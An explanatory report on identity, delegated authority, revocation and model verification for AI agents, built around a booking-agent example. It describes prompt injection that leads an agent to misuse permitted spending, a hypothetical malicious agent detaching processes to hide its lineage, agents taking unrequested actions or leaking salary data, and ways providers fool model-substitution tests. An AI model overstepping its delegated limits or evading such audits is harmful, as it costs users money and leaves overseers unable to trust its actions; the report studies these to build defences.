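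If the company copies a running booking agent and its private key to a second server, the airline can't tell the two apart, as with a shared key in AgentDID. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce uniqueness unless the key is bound to hardware. The company can let the original keep its identifier and give the copy a new identifier and key, with the original listed as its parent. If a thief made the copy, or nobody knows which one is the original, the company should withdraw the shared key and issue new identifiers to the agents it wants to keep. SPIFFE gives the same name to every copy that matches the same rule, so an administrator has to write narrower rules to give each copy its own name.

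Logs can sometimes reveal a copy that nobody announced. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) proposes a log in which each signed record of an action contains the hash of the same agent's previous record. It was an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and it expired on 3 December 2026. If an agent is copied after its 57th action, both copies will write a 58th record that points back to the 57th. The chain then has two branches, and an auditor can see that something split. A thief who keeps the stolen copy's actions out of the log would leave no such trace.

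A fork is an agent that starts with its parent's memory and then runs separately. The booking agent might split in two after reading Ana's instructions, so that one branch can look at flights while the other looks at hotels. Each branch should get a new identifier, with the same parent recorded for both. The time of the fork is often the most useful detail for an investigator. If the parent read a hostile web page at 10:02, a branch that began at 10:05 may have the hostile text in its memory, while one that began at 10:00 does not. The company can stop the 10:05 branch and leave the 10:00 branch running.

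Permissions are riskier to inherit than memories. If each branch inherits Ana's permission to spend €50, the two can spend €100 in total without either exceeding its limit. The company has to split the allowance between the branches or make them share it.

An upgrade raises the opposite problem, because the system changes while the task continues. If the company replaces the model halfway through Ana's request, the task identifier should stay the same, since she still wants the same thing, and only the system identifier should change. Hood's proposal makes this fairly easy because it gives the agent, the session and the task separate identifiers. The log also needs to record the time of the switch, or nobody will be able to tell which model ignored the price limit. AWS describes its workload identities as a stable anchor across deployment environments. This stability is convenient for access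 rules, but it could make an upgrade hard to notice unless somebody records the model version next to the name.

A change of owner is a better reason to end an identity. Hood requires a new agent identifier whenever an agent changes hands. This would keep a buyer from quietly taking over the agent's good reputation, which buyers can do on the ERC-8004 registry.

Chan and colleagues count a merged agent as a new instance, and its record should name both parents. If the originals stop running, their identities end. The merged agent shouldn't automatically receive both sets of permissions. One parent may have been allowed to read Ana's private email, and the other to browse the web and send messages. Each was reasonably safe by itself, but an agent with both sets could read private data, encounter strangers' instructions and send the data out. The programmer Simon Willison, cited by Kalyanasundaram,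 calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An investigator who found a leak would have to check both parents' histories, because the hostile instruction may have arrived through one and the data through the other.

The main problem with sub-agents that last only milliseconds is the overhead of identifying them. On AgentDID's test blockchain, registering an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds would take about 770 times its lifetime. If a sub-agent communicates only with its parent, the parent can identify it by a number in its log, recorded with the sub-agent's task and its start and end times, and that identity ends when the sub-agent does. The parent could hash the records of a thousand sub-agents together and sign the result once, much as the operator of an ANS log signs one root for many entries. A sub-agent that contacts the airline directly needs its own credential, or the airline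 will know only the parent.

All these records depend on the software that starts the agents. Steele's hypothetical malicious agent detaches a program from the process that launched it, which removes the link an investigator would want. Hood would treat a broken chain as evidence of forgery or omission, which is a sensible warning sign but doesn't identify the missing parent.

### Retiring an agent

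Token Security (2026) reports that 52% of organisations in the survey it sponsored had a defined process for creating agents or bringing them into service, while 21% had one for retiring them. The Cloud Security Alliance calls the resulting build-up of unused agents and live permissions "retirement debt". In a typical case, an employee might set up an agent to process invoices and then leave the company. The agent would still have access to the accounts, but nobody still at the company would know what it was for.

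Kalyanasundaram would prevent this by requiring a named owner at registration and regular checks that the owner is still there. When the company retires an agent, it should also remove the identities and delegated permissions of any sub-agents that came from it. Without ancestry records, the company may not know which sub-agents those are.

Short-lived credentials handle part of an agent's retirement automatically. The invoice agent's last certificate expires within an hour after the agent stops. But the rule that entitled it to a certificate remains, so if somebody restarts the program next year, it will get a new one. Retiring the agent properly therefore means stopping the program, deleting the rule, removing the agent's permissions and deleting its tokens from the vault. Permissions that customers granted at other companies have to be withdrawn separately.

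Many companies seem to do only some of this even in an emergency. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 49% of respondents in the Aembit-funded survey said they contain an agent by disabling its identity or revoking its tokens, and 42% said they shut down the environment it runs in. An agent without valid tokens can keep working on data it has already collected, and one whose environment has been shut down still has its permissions if someone restarts it.

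An agent's identifier should never be reassigned, because old log entries would then appear to describe the new agent. In Hood's scheme, a revoked identifier stays in the registry, marked as revoked.

The logs should last at least as long as somebody can still bring a claim. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the automatic logs of high-risk systems, a category that probably doesn't include a booking agent. Six months could be too short for Ana's airline anyway, because people book flights many months ahead and may dispute the charge only after the trip.

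Ancestry records are small and contain little information about the user, so a company can reasonably keep them longer than the chats. If each log entry contains only a hash of the chat, the company can delete the text without breaking the chain. The log will still show which agent changed the flight, when, and for which customer, but not whether Ana said €50, which the dispute over the €400 depends on.

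## How can an agent prove whom it acts for and what it may do?

The airline wouldn't need Ana's chat to settle the dispute if the booking agent's request had included her €50 limit in a form the airline could check. Several standards and proposals are meant to make that possible. They depend on distinguishing an agent that logs in as Ana from one that acts under its own name with her permission.

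### Logging in as Ana or acting for her

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define impersonation as having another party's rights, within some limits, while being indistinguishable from that party. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and uses some of Ana's rights on her behalf. The two leave different entries in the airline's log:

| | Impersonation | Delegation |
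|---|---|---|
| Customer | Ana | Ana |
| Who made the request | Ana | The booking agent, for Ana |
| Permission used | Ana's login | The agent's permission to change this booking |
| Result | Flight changed, €400 charged | Flight changed, €400 charged |

The airline would know from the delegation entry which agent made the change, and could block that agent without locking Ana out of her account. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* reports that many systems still log an agent's requests as if the user had made them. The problem is worst with agents that click through a website as a person would, because they bypass the controls on interfaces meant for programs.

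An agent that impersonates a user can still have limited access. For example, a token that names only Ana, not the agent, can expire after an hour or cover a single booking. The airline needs both the agent's name and the limits on its access, and a system can supply one without the other.

### How OAuth gives an agent limited access

OAuth was a response to an older version of this problem. Hardt (2012), in the main OAuth 2.0 standard, lists what goes wrong when people give their passwords to other companies' programs. Each program has to store the password and gets more access than it needs. The user can't shut out one program without changing the password for all of them, and a breach at any of the companies exposes the account. OAuth gives the program an access token instead. For Ana's assistant, it would work like this:

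1. The assistant sends Ana to the airline's login page with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. Ana logs in there and approves the list. The assistant never sees her password.
3. The airline's authorization server, the system that issues tokens, sends the assistant a temporary code through Ana's browser.
4. The assistant proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token.
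5. The assistant sends the token with each request, and the airline's booking system checks that the token covers the request.

Each service decides which permissions to offer. If the airline offers only "manage my bookings", Ana has nowhere to enter a €50 limit. The token also may not show which agent is using it, because many agents can share one company's OAuth registration (McGuinness, 2026, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual draft).

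Token exchange can add the agent's name. When the assistant hands the work to the booking agent, the authorization server receives a token representing Ana and another representing the booking agent, such as its workload credential. The server can issue a new token whose "sub" (subject) field names Ana and whose "act" (actor) field names the booking agent. If the booking agent passes the work to a payment agent, the server can nest the old "act" field inside the new one, so that the token lists both agents. If a request includes only Ana's token, the exchange can only produce impersonation, not delegation. Even when the request includes both tokens, the server's operator decides whether the new token will name both parties.

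The standard requires the airline to base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. An investigator can still use the list of earlier actors. A "may_act" field in Ana's token can name the agent that may act for her, so the server can refuse anyone else.

### From ordinary language to enforceable limits

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) builds on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, the standard behind buttons such as "sign in with Google". The design uses three tokens. The user token, which login providers already issue, identifies the user, Ana. The agent token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and known weaknesses. Ana signs the delegation token, which contains hashes of the other two, the limits on what the agent may do, and either an expiry time or an address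 for checking whether she has withdrawn it. Because of the hashes, a thief can't simply attach Ana's permission to a different agent.

Ana's signature would give the airline evidence from Ana herself, whereas a token from the assistant's company provides only the company's claim. South and colleagues want the signature to show that she knowingly granted the permission. But most people don't manage signing keys, so her phone or login provider would probably keep the key for her. If the phone or provider signed automatically in the background, the signature would be little evidence of what she knew.

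A related proposal, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), requires tokens to name whoever delegated authority most recently. It recommends stating a purpose but makes the full delegation chain and any constraints optional. A token could therefore comply without including the €50 limit.

Ana will express the limits in ordinary language. South and colleagues propose that a language model translate them into a structured policy, which she reviews and corrects before it takes effect. In their example, a user lets an agent read and write to directories about "projectAlpha" but keeps it out of the financial folders. The model turns this into a list of allowed and forbidden directories, and ordinary software enforces the list.

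South and colleagues recommend limiting resources first, because software can list and check accounts, folders and budgets. Limits on tasks are harder to enforce. For example, a payment system can enforce "spend at most $500 from this card", but not "find me a sensible flight". They would treat the task description as guidance for the agent and rely on the resource limits if the agent misunderstands the task or is tricked.

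The weak point is the model's translation of the user's instructions into a policy. The model may misread "private emails", the user may miss the mistake in a long policy, and an attacker may target the model that writes the policy. South and colleagues leave it to future work to test how reliably models translate such instructions.

### A $500 trip with a $300 flight

Suppose that Ana next asks the assistant to arrange a weekend in Boston for at most $500. The assistant keeps $200 for the hotel and asks the booking agent to buy a flight from one particular airline. In simplified form, the tokens contain:

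| | Assistant's token | Booking agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Acting for | Ana | Ana |
| Current actor | Assistant | Booking agent |
| Earlier actor | None | Assistant |
| May buy | Flights and hotels | One flight, from this airline |
| Limit | $500 | $300 |
| Expires | 6 p.m. | 2:30 p.m. |

When the booking agent tries to buy a ticket, the airline checks that:

1. an issuer it trusts signed the token, and nobody has changed it since;
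2. the token is meant for this airline and hasn't expired;
3. the sender holds the private key of the agent named as the current actor;
4. the booking agent's permissions lie within the assistant's, and the assistant's within Ana's;
5. nobody has withdrawn any of these grants;
6. the purchase is a flight that costs no more than $300.

A $280 ticket passes. If the booking agent tries to buy a $340 ticket, the last check fails, even though Ana allowed $500 for the trip. Changing the token's limit from 300 to 500 would invalidate the signature. A copy of the assistant's token would fail the third check, though a plain bearer token would pass because it isn't tied to a key. The booking agent can ask the assistant for a larger limit, and the assistant can agree if it finds a cheaper hotel.

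The limit works only if the airline enforces it, and South and colleagues acknowledge that relying on outside parties creates a point of failure. But an airline that ignored a signed $300 limit would have a weak case for demanding payment.

### Tokens that an agent can narrow offline

Token exchange requires the assistant to contact an authorization server each time it hands over part of its authority. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* notes that this makes it easier to control policy and withdraw permissions but slows the work down. Macaroons and Biscuits, two other kinds of token, let the assistant make a copy with narrower permissions by itself.

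A macaroon uses a function called an HMAC, which computes a short code from a secret key and a text. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. The issuer, with secret key k, computes the first code:

s₀ = HMAC(k, token's name)

The assistant adds a restriction by using that code as the next key:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "at most $300")

It then gives the booking agent the token's name, the restriction and s₁, but not s₀. The booking agent can add further restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove the $300 limit without s₀. If the airline knows k, it can repeat the calculation and compare the results.

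Prakash (2026) points out in *AIP* that any relying party that can check a macaroon can also forge one. That may be acceptable inside one company, but not between an assistant and forty airlines. Biscuit tokens use digital signatures instead. The issuer signs a first block of text, and each holder can append another signed block that narrows the permissions. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the chain but can't forge one.

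The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) in Prakash's paper builds on Biscuit. It was motivated partly by a scan of about 2,000 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. The scan found none with authentication. In Prakash's worked example, a person's system signs a block that allows an agent to search, send email, spend up to 500 cents and delegate up to three levels deep. That agent appends a block that allows a specialist agent only to search and spend up to 100 cents, and gives the purpose as research on climate policy. When the specialist finishes, it can append a record of the cost and a hash of the result. This record is the specialist's own account of its work unless somebody else checks and signs it.

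The cryptographic checks are fast enough that they are clearly not the bottleneck. A token for a single delegation took 0.049 milliseconds to verify in one programming language and 0.189 in another. Each further delegation added 340 to 380 bytes, and a chain of five took less than a millisecond to verify. In ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the protocol accounted for 2.35 of 2,749 milliseconds on average, or less than 0.1%. Prakash ran all the tests on one machine, without the delays of a real network.

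The security results are less informative. AIP rejected all 600 attacks, but these were six scripted attacks repeated 100 times each. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six. They missed the attack that delegated too many times and the one that left the purpose blank, because they have no rules about either. AIP requires agents to state a purpose, but a false one could satisfy the rule.

AIP also doesn't track total spending. Its budget is a ceiling written into each token, so two booking agents with $300 tokens could together spend more than Ana's $500, just as forked agents can when each inherits her full allowance. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the identity company ChainIT, proposes reserving the money before issuing permission to pay, so that two simultaneous requests can't use the same $300. That solves the problem, but the agent has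 to contact a shared server again, which offline tokens were meant to avoid.

### Broken links and withdrawn grants

A chain is useful only if the airline can check all of it. In Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, a conceptual design, the check is a function:

Verify(C, π, Δ, P, S) → true or false

C is the set of credentials, π is proof that the agent controls them, and Δ is the ordered list of grants from a trusted starting point to the agent. P contains the relying party's rules, and S contains current information about withdrawals. The result is true only if every part is valid.

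Suppose the assistant tells the booking agent in an ordinary message that it may spend $300, and the booking agent then issues a validly signed $250 grant to a payment agent. The airline can verify that the booking agent issued the grant, but not that it had the authority to do so. The payment agent's true limit is the smallest limit anywhere in the chain, so the airline can't calculate it if any limit is missing, even if every later grant is signed.

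Nested "act" fields only partly solve this. They can list earlier actors, so Prakash overstates the problem in writing that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain. But McGuinness notes that a server that copies those names into a new token hasn't necessarily authenticated the actors itself. The airline is trusting the last server's account of what happened earlier. McGuinness's draft would standardise how tokens name the actors, but each organisation would still decide which agents may act for which users.

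Withdrawing a grant should cancel everything that depends on it and nothing else. If Ana withdraws the assistant's authority, the booking agent and the payment agent should lose theirs too. If the assistant withdraws only the booking agent's authority, the hotel search should continue. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called VERA that keeps a shared agent available as long as at least one independent chain of permission to it remains valid. If Ana and a colleague use the same hotel agent, it can therefore keep working for the colleague after Ana's grant ends, but it shouldn't be able to make bookings for Ana.

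In practice, withdrawing permission often doesn't cancel the tokens derived from it. Jones and colleagues describe token exchange as a one-time event that doesn't closely tie the new token to the old one, and they leave it to each system to pass on withdrawals. If Ana changes her mind at 2 p.m., the booking agent's token may still work until 2:30. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation largely unsolved, and harder still when agents have created narrower tokens offline, because the issuer may not know those tokens exist.

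Several measures partly address the problem of withdrawing an agent's access too late. AIP relies on tokens that expire in under an hour, and its test software doesn't check for withdrawals. Short-lived tokens are awkward for an agent that watches fares for three weeks, because it must keep renewing them, but each renewal lets the server refuse. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets companies notify each other quickly when somebody withdraws access. A token can also be limited to a number of uses, such as one booking, which limits the damage if a withdrawal comes late. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a system called PORTICO, which withdraws an agent's permissions as soon as the subtask that needed them is finished.

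### Permission is not intention

Even a perfect chain shows only that Ana allowed this kind of purchase, not that she wanted this one. If a hostile web page persuades the booking agent to buy a useless $290 ticket from the permitted airline, every check will succeed. Prakash says that AIP doesn't address misuse within the permitted limits. Zhou and Zhang argue that information an agent reads may influence its decisions but shouldn't give it new authority. Tokens can enforce the restriction on authority, since the web page can't raise the $300 limit, but the airline can't learn from them why the agent chose this ticket.

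Agents can also overstep without an attacker. Rashidi cites measurements in which agents took harmless actions that nobody had asked for at rates of up to 17.1%. Even an agent that follows its instructions can do something its user would object to. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* gives the example of a finance chief whose agent answers questions in a company chat. The agent is allowed to read salary data because the finance chief is, so it might reveal salaries to everyone in the chat.

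The difference between permission and intention also affects who pays. Under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, an agent's act can bind a principal if a reasonable outsider would think the agent was authorised, even if the principal never gave permission. South and colleagues hope that checkable delegation will reduce the need to rely on appearances, though they are unsure how the doctrine will apply to AI agents. A signed $300 limit could protect Ana from a $400 charge, but it would probably make the useless $290 ticket harder to dispute.

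*Identity Management for Agentic AI* explains why asking Ana to approve every action doesn't scale. In its example, a marketing analyst tells an agent to shift an advertising budget towards whatever gets the most clicks, and the agent makes hundreds of changes in a few seconds. Nobody can review that many requests properly, so people start approving them without reading. The paper recommends setting fixed limits for routine actions and asking the user only when something is unusual. The agent can send that question to the user's phone through a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication and carry on with other work while it waits. Somebody still has to decide what counts as unusual, and South and colleagues warn that under a bad rule the agent will either ask too often or do something important without asking.

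When the system asks the user for approval, it can tie the answer to a specific transaction. Google's Agent Payments Protocol does this with two signed records. An "intent mandate" records the user's general instruction, and a "cart mandate" records approval of a particular purchase. But if the user has authorised a task in advance, the agent can create the cart mandate itself when the purchase meets the stated conditions. The record then shows that the purchase matched the instruction, but doesn't show that anyone reviewed it.

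Blackburn and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which the user approves a hash of the payment details, including the payee, amount, currency and destination account. The resulting credential works once, and only for that payment, so changing the price or account later invalidates it. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar design called SUDP, in which a separate custodian holds the user's credentials and carries out only the operation that the user approved. The agent never has the credentials, so a hijacked agent can't use them for anything else.

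Exact approval would probably have prevented Ana's original dispute, because her phone would have shown a €400 charge before the airline made it. It works best if the phone takes the details from the payment request, because an agent that writes the description could call a €400 flight change a €40 one. Ana also has to read what she approves, which is reasonable to expect for one flight but not for every seat choice and baggage fee.

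## Can anyone verify which model and software an agent runs?

Even if the airline has checked every signature and Ana has approved the exact fare, the airline doesn't know what produced the request, because the company behind Ana's assistant can give its signing key to any program. That program might run a cheaper model than the company advertises, an old version with a known fault, or a copy of the model without its safety training.

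The company may not know either, because it rents its model. Many businesses do this through a gateway, a reseller that offers several developers' models over one connection. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trained software to recognise models by their answers to 55 questions. The software identified 97% of replies from OpenAI's own service as GPT-5. For the nine gateways that sold GPT-5, the share identified as GPT-5 ranged from 13% to 97%.

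*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appear in 187 academic papers. Of 24 model offerings tested from three of these resellers, 11 failed an identity check. Two advertised as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Neither study had access to the services' internal systems, so the mismatches are evidence of substitution but don't show who caused it or why.

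### Signed model files

As the simplest safeguard, the developer hashes the model's weights file and signs the hash, so a company that downloads the file can check, before running the model, that nobody has altered it. Otsuka and colleagues describe two tools from ordinary software, Sigstore and SLSA, that extend such records to training and fine-tuning. They also mention a proposal to put the model's hash in an agent's DID document, so that any change to the model would invalidate the agent's identity.

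But somebody would have to notice the change, and the airline can't hash a file on another company's server. That company could also publish the hash of one model while running another.

### How a processor vouches for software

Remote attestation gives the job of measuring the software to the processor. Recent server chips from Intel and AMD can create a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory the chip encrypts with keys that the machine's main operating system never has. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA extends this protection to GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic. If the assistant's company ran its own model on such machines, the airline could check the booking agent as follows:

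1. The company publishes its software, the hash of its model file, and the value that the processor should compute from them.
2. When the protected area starts, the processor hashes the software as it loads. The result is the measurement. The software then hashes the model file and refuses to run a file that doesn't match.
3. The airline sends a nonce.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and the nonce, with a key that the chipmaker has certified. The GPU signs a second report, which shows that it is a genuine NVIDIA chip in protected mode.
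5. The airline checks the signatures and the nonce, and compares the measurement with the published value.
6. The report also includes a public key for the connection. The private key exists only inside the protected area, so the airline knows that the messages come from there.

SPIRE also checks a program before issuing a credential, but the deployer runs those checks itself. Here the chip signs the evidence, so the airline doesn't have to rely on the company's own claims.

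The protection slows a busy machine only slightly. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one NVIDIA GPU with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or about 3%. With a single request, it fell by 15%.

### Apple's and Meta's deployments

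Apple and Meta already use attestation in consumer products, though for a different purpose. It lets a user's phone check a server before sending it private data.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for the phone. As Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains, the phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose measured software matches a release in a public log can read it. Apple therefore can't give one user different software without failing the check or leaving a public trace. Researchers can download the software for each release and run it on a Mac, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) lists three layers of hardware there: Intel's protected processors, NVIDIA's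 protected GPUs and a Google security chip.

Meta uses AMD and NVIDIA chips for AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a similar check, in which the phone compares the server's measurements with a third party's record before connecting. Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine the system before release. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them serious. One serious problem was that the attestation didn't guarantee freshness, which is the purpose of the nonce in step 3. Even with Meta's resources, the attestation was initially unsafe to rely on, though CyberInsider's *WhatsApp Private Inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026) reports that Meta fixed all the problems before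 release.

Both companies control the phone software that does the checking, so it already has the expected measurements. An airline that dealt with hundreds of companies' agents would receive many hashes it had never seen. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of protected computing for agents, notes that attestation is useful only to the extent that the relying party can interpret it. The airline would probably need an auditor to examine each release and endorse its hash.

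### What a measurement leaves out

The processor measures software when it loads, so the measurement doesn't cover Ana's instructions, the agent's memory or the web pages it reads, which all arrive later. Trail of Bits advises never trusting data outside the measurement, but an agent can hardly follow that advice, since its job is to act on such data. Like a workload certificate, the measurement would stay valid after a prompt injection.

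*When Agents Handle Secrets* adds that the protected area excludes outside tools and services, and may exclude memory services too. If the booking agent gets prices from a fare-comparison site, the attestation covers the agent's program but not the site.

The same applies to the model itself if the agent calls it over the internet. If the measured program does little more than forward Ana's request to a rented model, the airline learns only which program forwarded it. The airline would need separate attestation from the model's host to learn which model replied, and a gateway between the program and the host could break the link. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes the Trusted Agent Platform, a design that runs several agents in one protected area and combines their measurements into a single identity. That would suit the assistant and the booking agent, which one company runs, but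 it wouldn't cover a model that the company reaches through someone else's service.

### Attacks on protected processors

In 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks on these chips, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each uses a small device placed between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same design choice. As long as the key doesn't change, the chips encrypt the same data at the same address identically every time, which helps an attacker extract secrets.

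WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail works on the newer type, so it can attack the latest protected processors from Intel and AMD. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes TEE.fail as cheap and simple, although the attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system.

The worst consequence for identity is the theft of attestation keys, which could let a deployer sign a report for an approved model while running a different one. SC Media reports that stolen keys could also undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation, and that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. According to *TEE Anchor*, a real fix would require new hardware. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that chip designers had given up resistance to physical attacks for speed. A guide to AMD's version,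 *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), likewise lists whoever hosts the machine among the parties a user must trust.

That may be acceptable for Apple's customers, because Google guards its data centres and would lose a great deal if it attacked its own machines. It is a bigger problem for Ana's airline, because the airline wants to check the deployer, and the deployer may own the machine.

An ordinary attestation report doesn't reveal where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes matching it with a second report, signed by a cloud provider, showing that the machine is in the provider's data centre. *TEE Anchor* also proposes adding an organisation's endorsement. Either measure would make cheating harder, but the airline would again have to trust a company as well as the chip. Physical security at the data centre doesn't stop every attack, because some use only software. *Insecure Despite Proven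 Updated* (2026) describes one that extracted a secret underlying the attestation keys on an older line of AMD server processors.

### Proofs that a model produced an answer

A zero-knowledge proof needs no special chip. The developer publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. Whoever runs the model computes a proof that weights matching the commitment produced this output from this input. The airline can check the proof without seeing the weights. It still has to know that the commitment belongs to the right model, as with a published measurement.

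Producing a proof is slow because a language model makes a separate pass through its network for each token it writes. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, and another, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At zkLLM's rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.36 seconds to check it.

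Newer systems are faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a proof covering 512 tokens on a 13-billion-parameter model in 131 seconds, plus roughly half an hour to commit to the weights. But it proves claims about a model's training, not about its answers to customers. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the work by layer and produces a proof of under 4 kilobytes for each, but it was tested only up to a network width of 768, the same as the smallest GPT-2 model from 2019. Leading commercial models are probably far larger than any of these.

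*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes reducing the computation needed by checking values along a path through the network instead of every calculation. The company takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to its record of the calculation, and the customer takes about 12 milliseconds to check the proof. But the proof includes some of the model's weights, which many developers would be unwilling to reveal.

### Repeating some of the work

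An auditor who has the model's weights and accurate records of the agent's past requests can rerun a random sample of the requests and compare the answers. If the company used a cheaper model for a tenth of its requests, a sample of 30 would include at least one of those requests with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of two open models, with the models set to always choose the most likely token. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because the hardware and software differed. An auditor therefore has to tolerate small differences, which may allow a slightly altered model to pass.

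Log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each token, give a stronger signal. Cai and colleagues call them the best software-based evidence, but some services don't provide them and others could stop doing so.

### Statistical tests for a swapped model

A customer who receives only text can still look for signs of a different model. Asking the model its name is nearly useless. When Cai and colleagues used system prompts to tell three models that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models identified themselves correctly much less often. Software that classifies writing style works better when the models are very different, and was about 98% accurate in earlier work. But it was only about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, when Cai and colleagues used it to tell models from quantized copies, which store the weights less precisely to save money.

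Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested two methods of detecting model substitution on services they had set up themselves, so they knew which model each service ran. LLMmap, which compares a service's replies to chosen questions with a library of replies from known models, missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of honest services. Model equality testing, which compares two sets of replies statistically, missed 18.67% and wrongly flagged 4.67%.

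Those services swapped the model for every request, but a provider trying to avoid detection would do so only occasionally. When Cai and colleagues had a quantized copy of the model produce 20% of the replies, model equality testing did no better than chance at detecting the substitution.

Two newer tests are designed for partial substitution, where a service sends only some requests to a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes one of these, which asks the service for random numbers or strings because each model's answers are biased in their own way. The test measures how often the genuine model gives an unusual reply (a), how often the suspected substitute does (q), and how often the service does (f). The share of swapped requests is then about (f − a) / (q − a). If a is 5%, q is 65% and f is 23%, the estimate is 30%.

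In tests on commercial models, one method detected 30% substitution 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false alarms, for pairs of models different enough to separate. It also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, because of differences in quantization and low-level software. These flags are useful to a customer who wants identical behaviour, but they don't prove anyone lied about the model's name.

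Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to allow for such honest differences. They run the claimed model themselves and measure how surprising it finds each reply:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A reply with an expected surprise of 120, a standard deviation of 10 and an actual surprise of 155 would score 3.5. Providers use different temperatures (settings for how random the output is), which can shift all the scores, so the test first finds the temperature at which the scores sum to about zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3 and flags the service if there are more than an honest provider would normally produce. The limit was between 5 and 8 replies out of 200, depending on the model and type of request.

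Mei and colleagues checked the test on 26 apparently honest services, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each. With 200 requests, the test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

On long replies, the test almost never detected the claimed model's previous release when that release ran on its developer's own platform, even at 25% substitution. Heavily quantized copies passed on short replies. The test also flagged one service in 79% to 99% of audits because the service added its own system prompt. Nearly every agent has a system prompt, so the method works much better for the assistant's company checking its supplier than for the airline checking the assistant.

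A provider can also prepare for tests. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could recognise standard test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Requests for random numbers would be fairly easy to recognise. Mei and colleagues use ordinary prompts, which would probably be harder to recognise. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite work in which researchers trained a weaker model to pass fingerprint tests.

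### Cost, trust and secrecy

| Method | Cost | Who must the relying party trust? | Can the model stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | About 3% of output on a busy machine | The chipmaker, the machine's host and whoever endorses the measurement | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Minutes or more per token for models of 7 to 13 billion parameters | Whoever links the commitment to the model | Yes |
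| Repeating a sample | The cost of running the sampled requests again | The auditor, and whoever keeps the records | Only if the auditor keeps it secret |
| Statistical test | Under 16 cents and a few GPU minutes for *API-TAIL* | The tester, and the source of the genuine model | Yes for tests that use only text; *API-TAIL* needs the weights |

Attestation is currently the most practical way to verify a secret model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes it for research funders, which could prove which approved system assessed an application without publishing the system. Attestation is much less convincing when the deployer keeps the machine in its own office. Statistical tests are the only method in the table that needs no cooperation from the provider. They also use few enough resources to repeat, which matters because a service can change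 its model after passing a test.

### A known model can still behave badly

Even with perfect proof of which model an agent runs, the airline would not know how the agent will behave. *AMD SEV-SNP* makes this point about software in general, explaining that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. Identity is still useful because it lets people apply what they already know about a model. For instance, the airline could refuse agents that run a version with a known fault.

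A service can pass a fingerprint test for a model and still perform much worse than the developer's own version. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested three resellers of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three passed the fingerprint test, but the model's accuracy on a medical exam fell from 84% on Google's own service to about 37% on theirs. The researchers couldn't establish the cause. The fingerprint may have been wrong, or the resellers may have run the right model badly.

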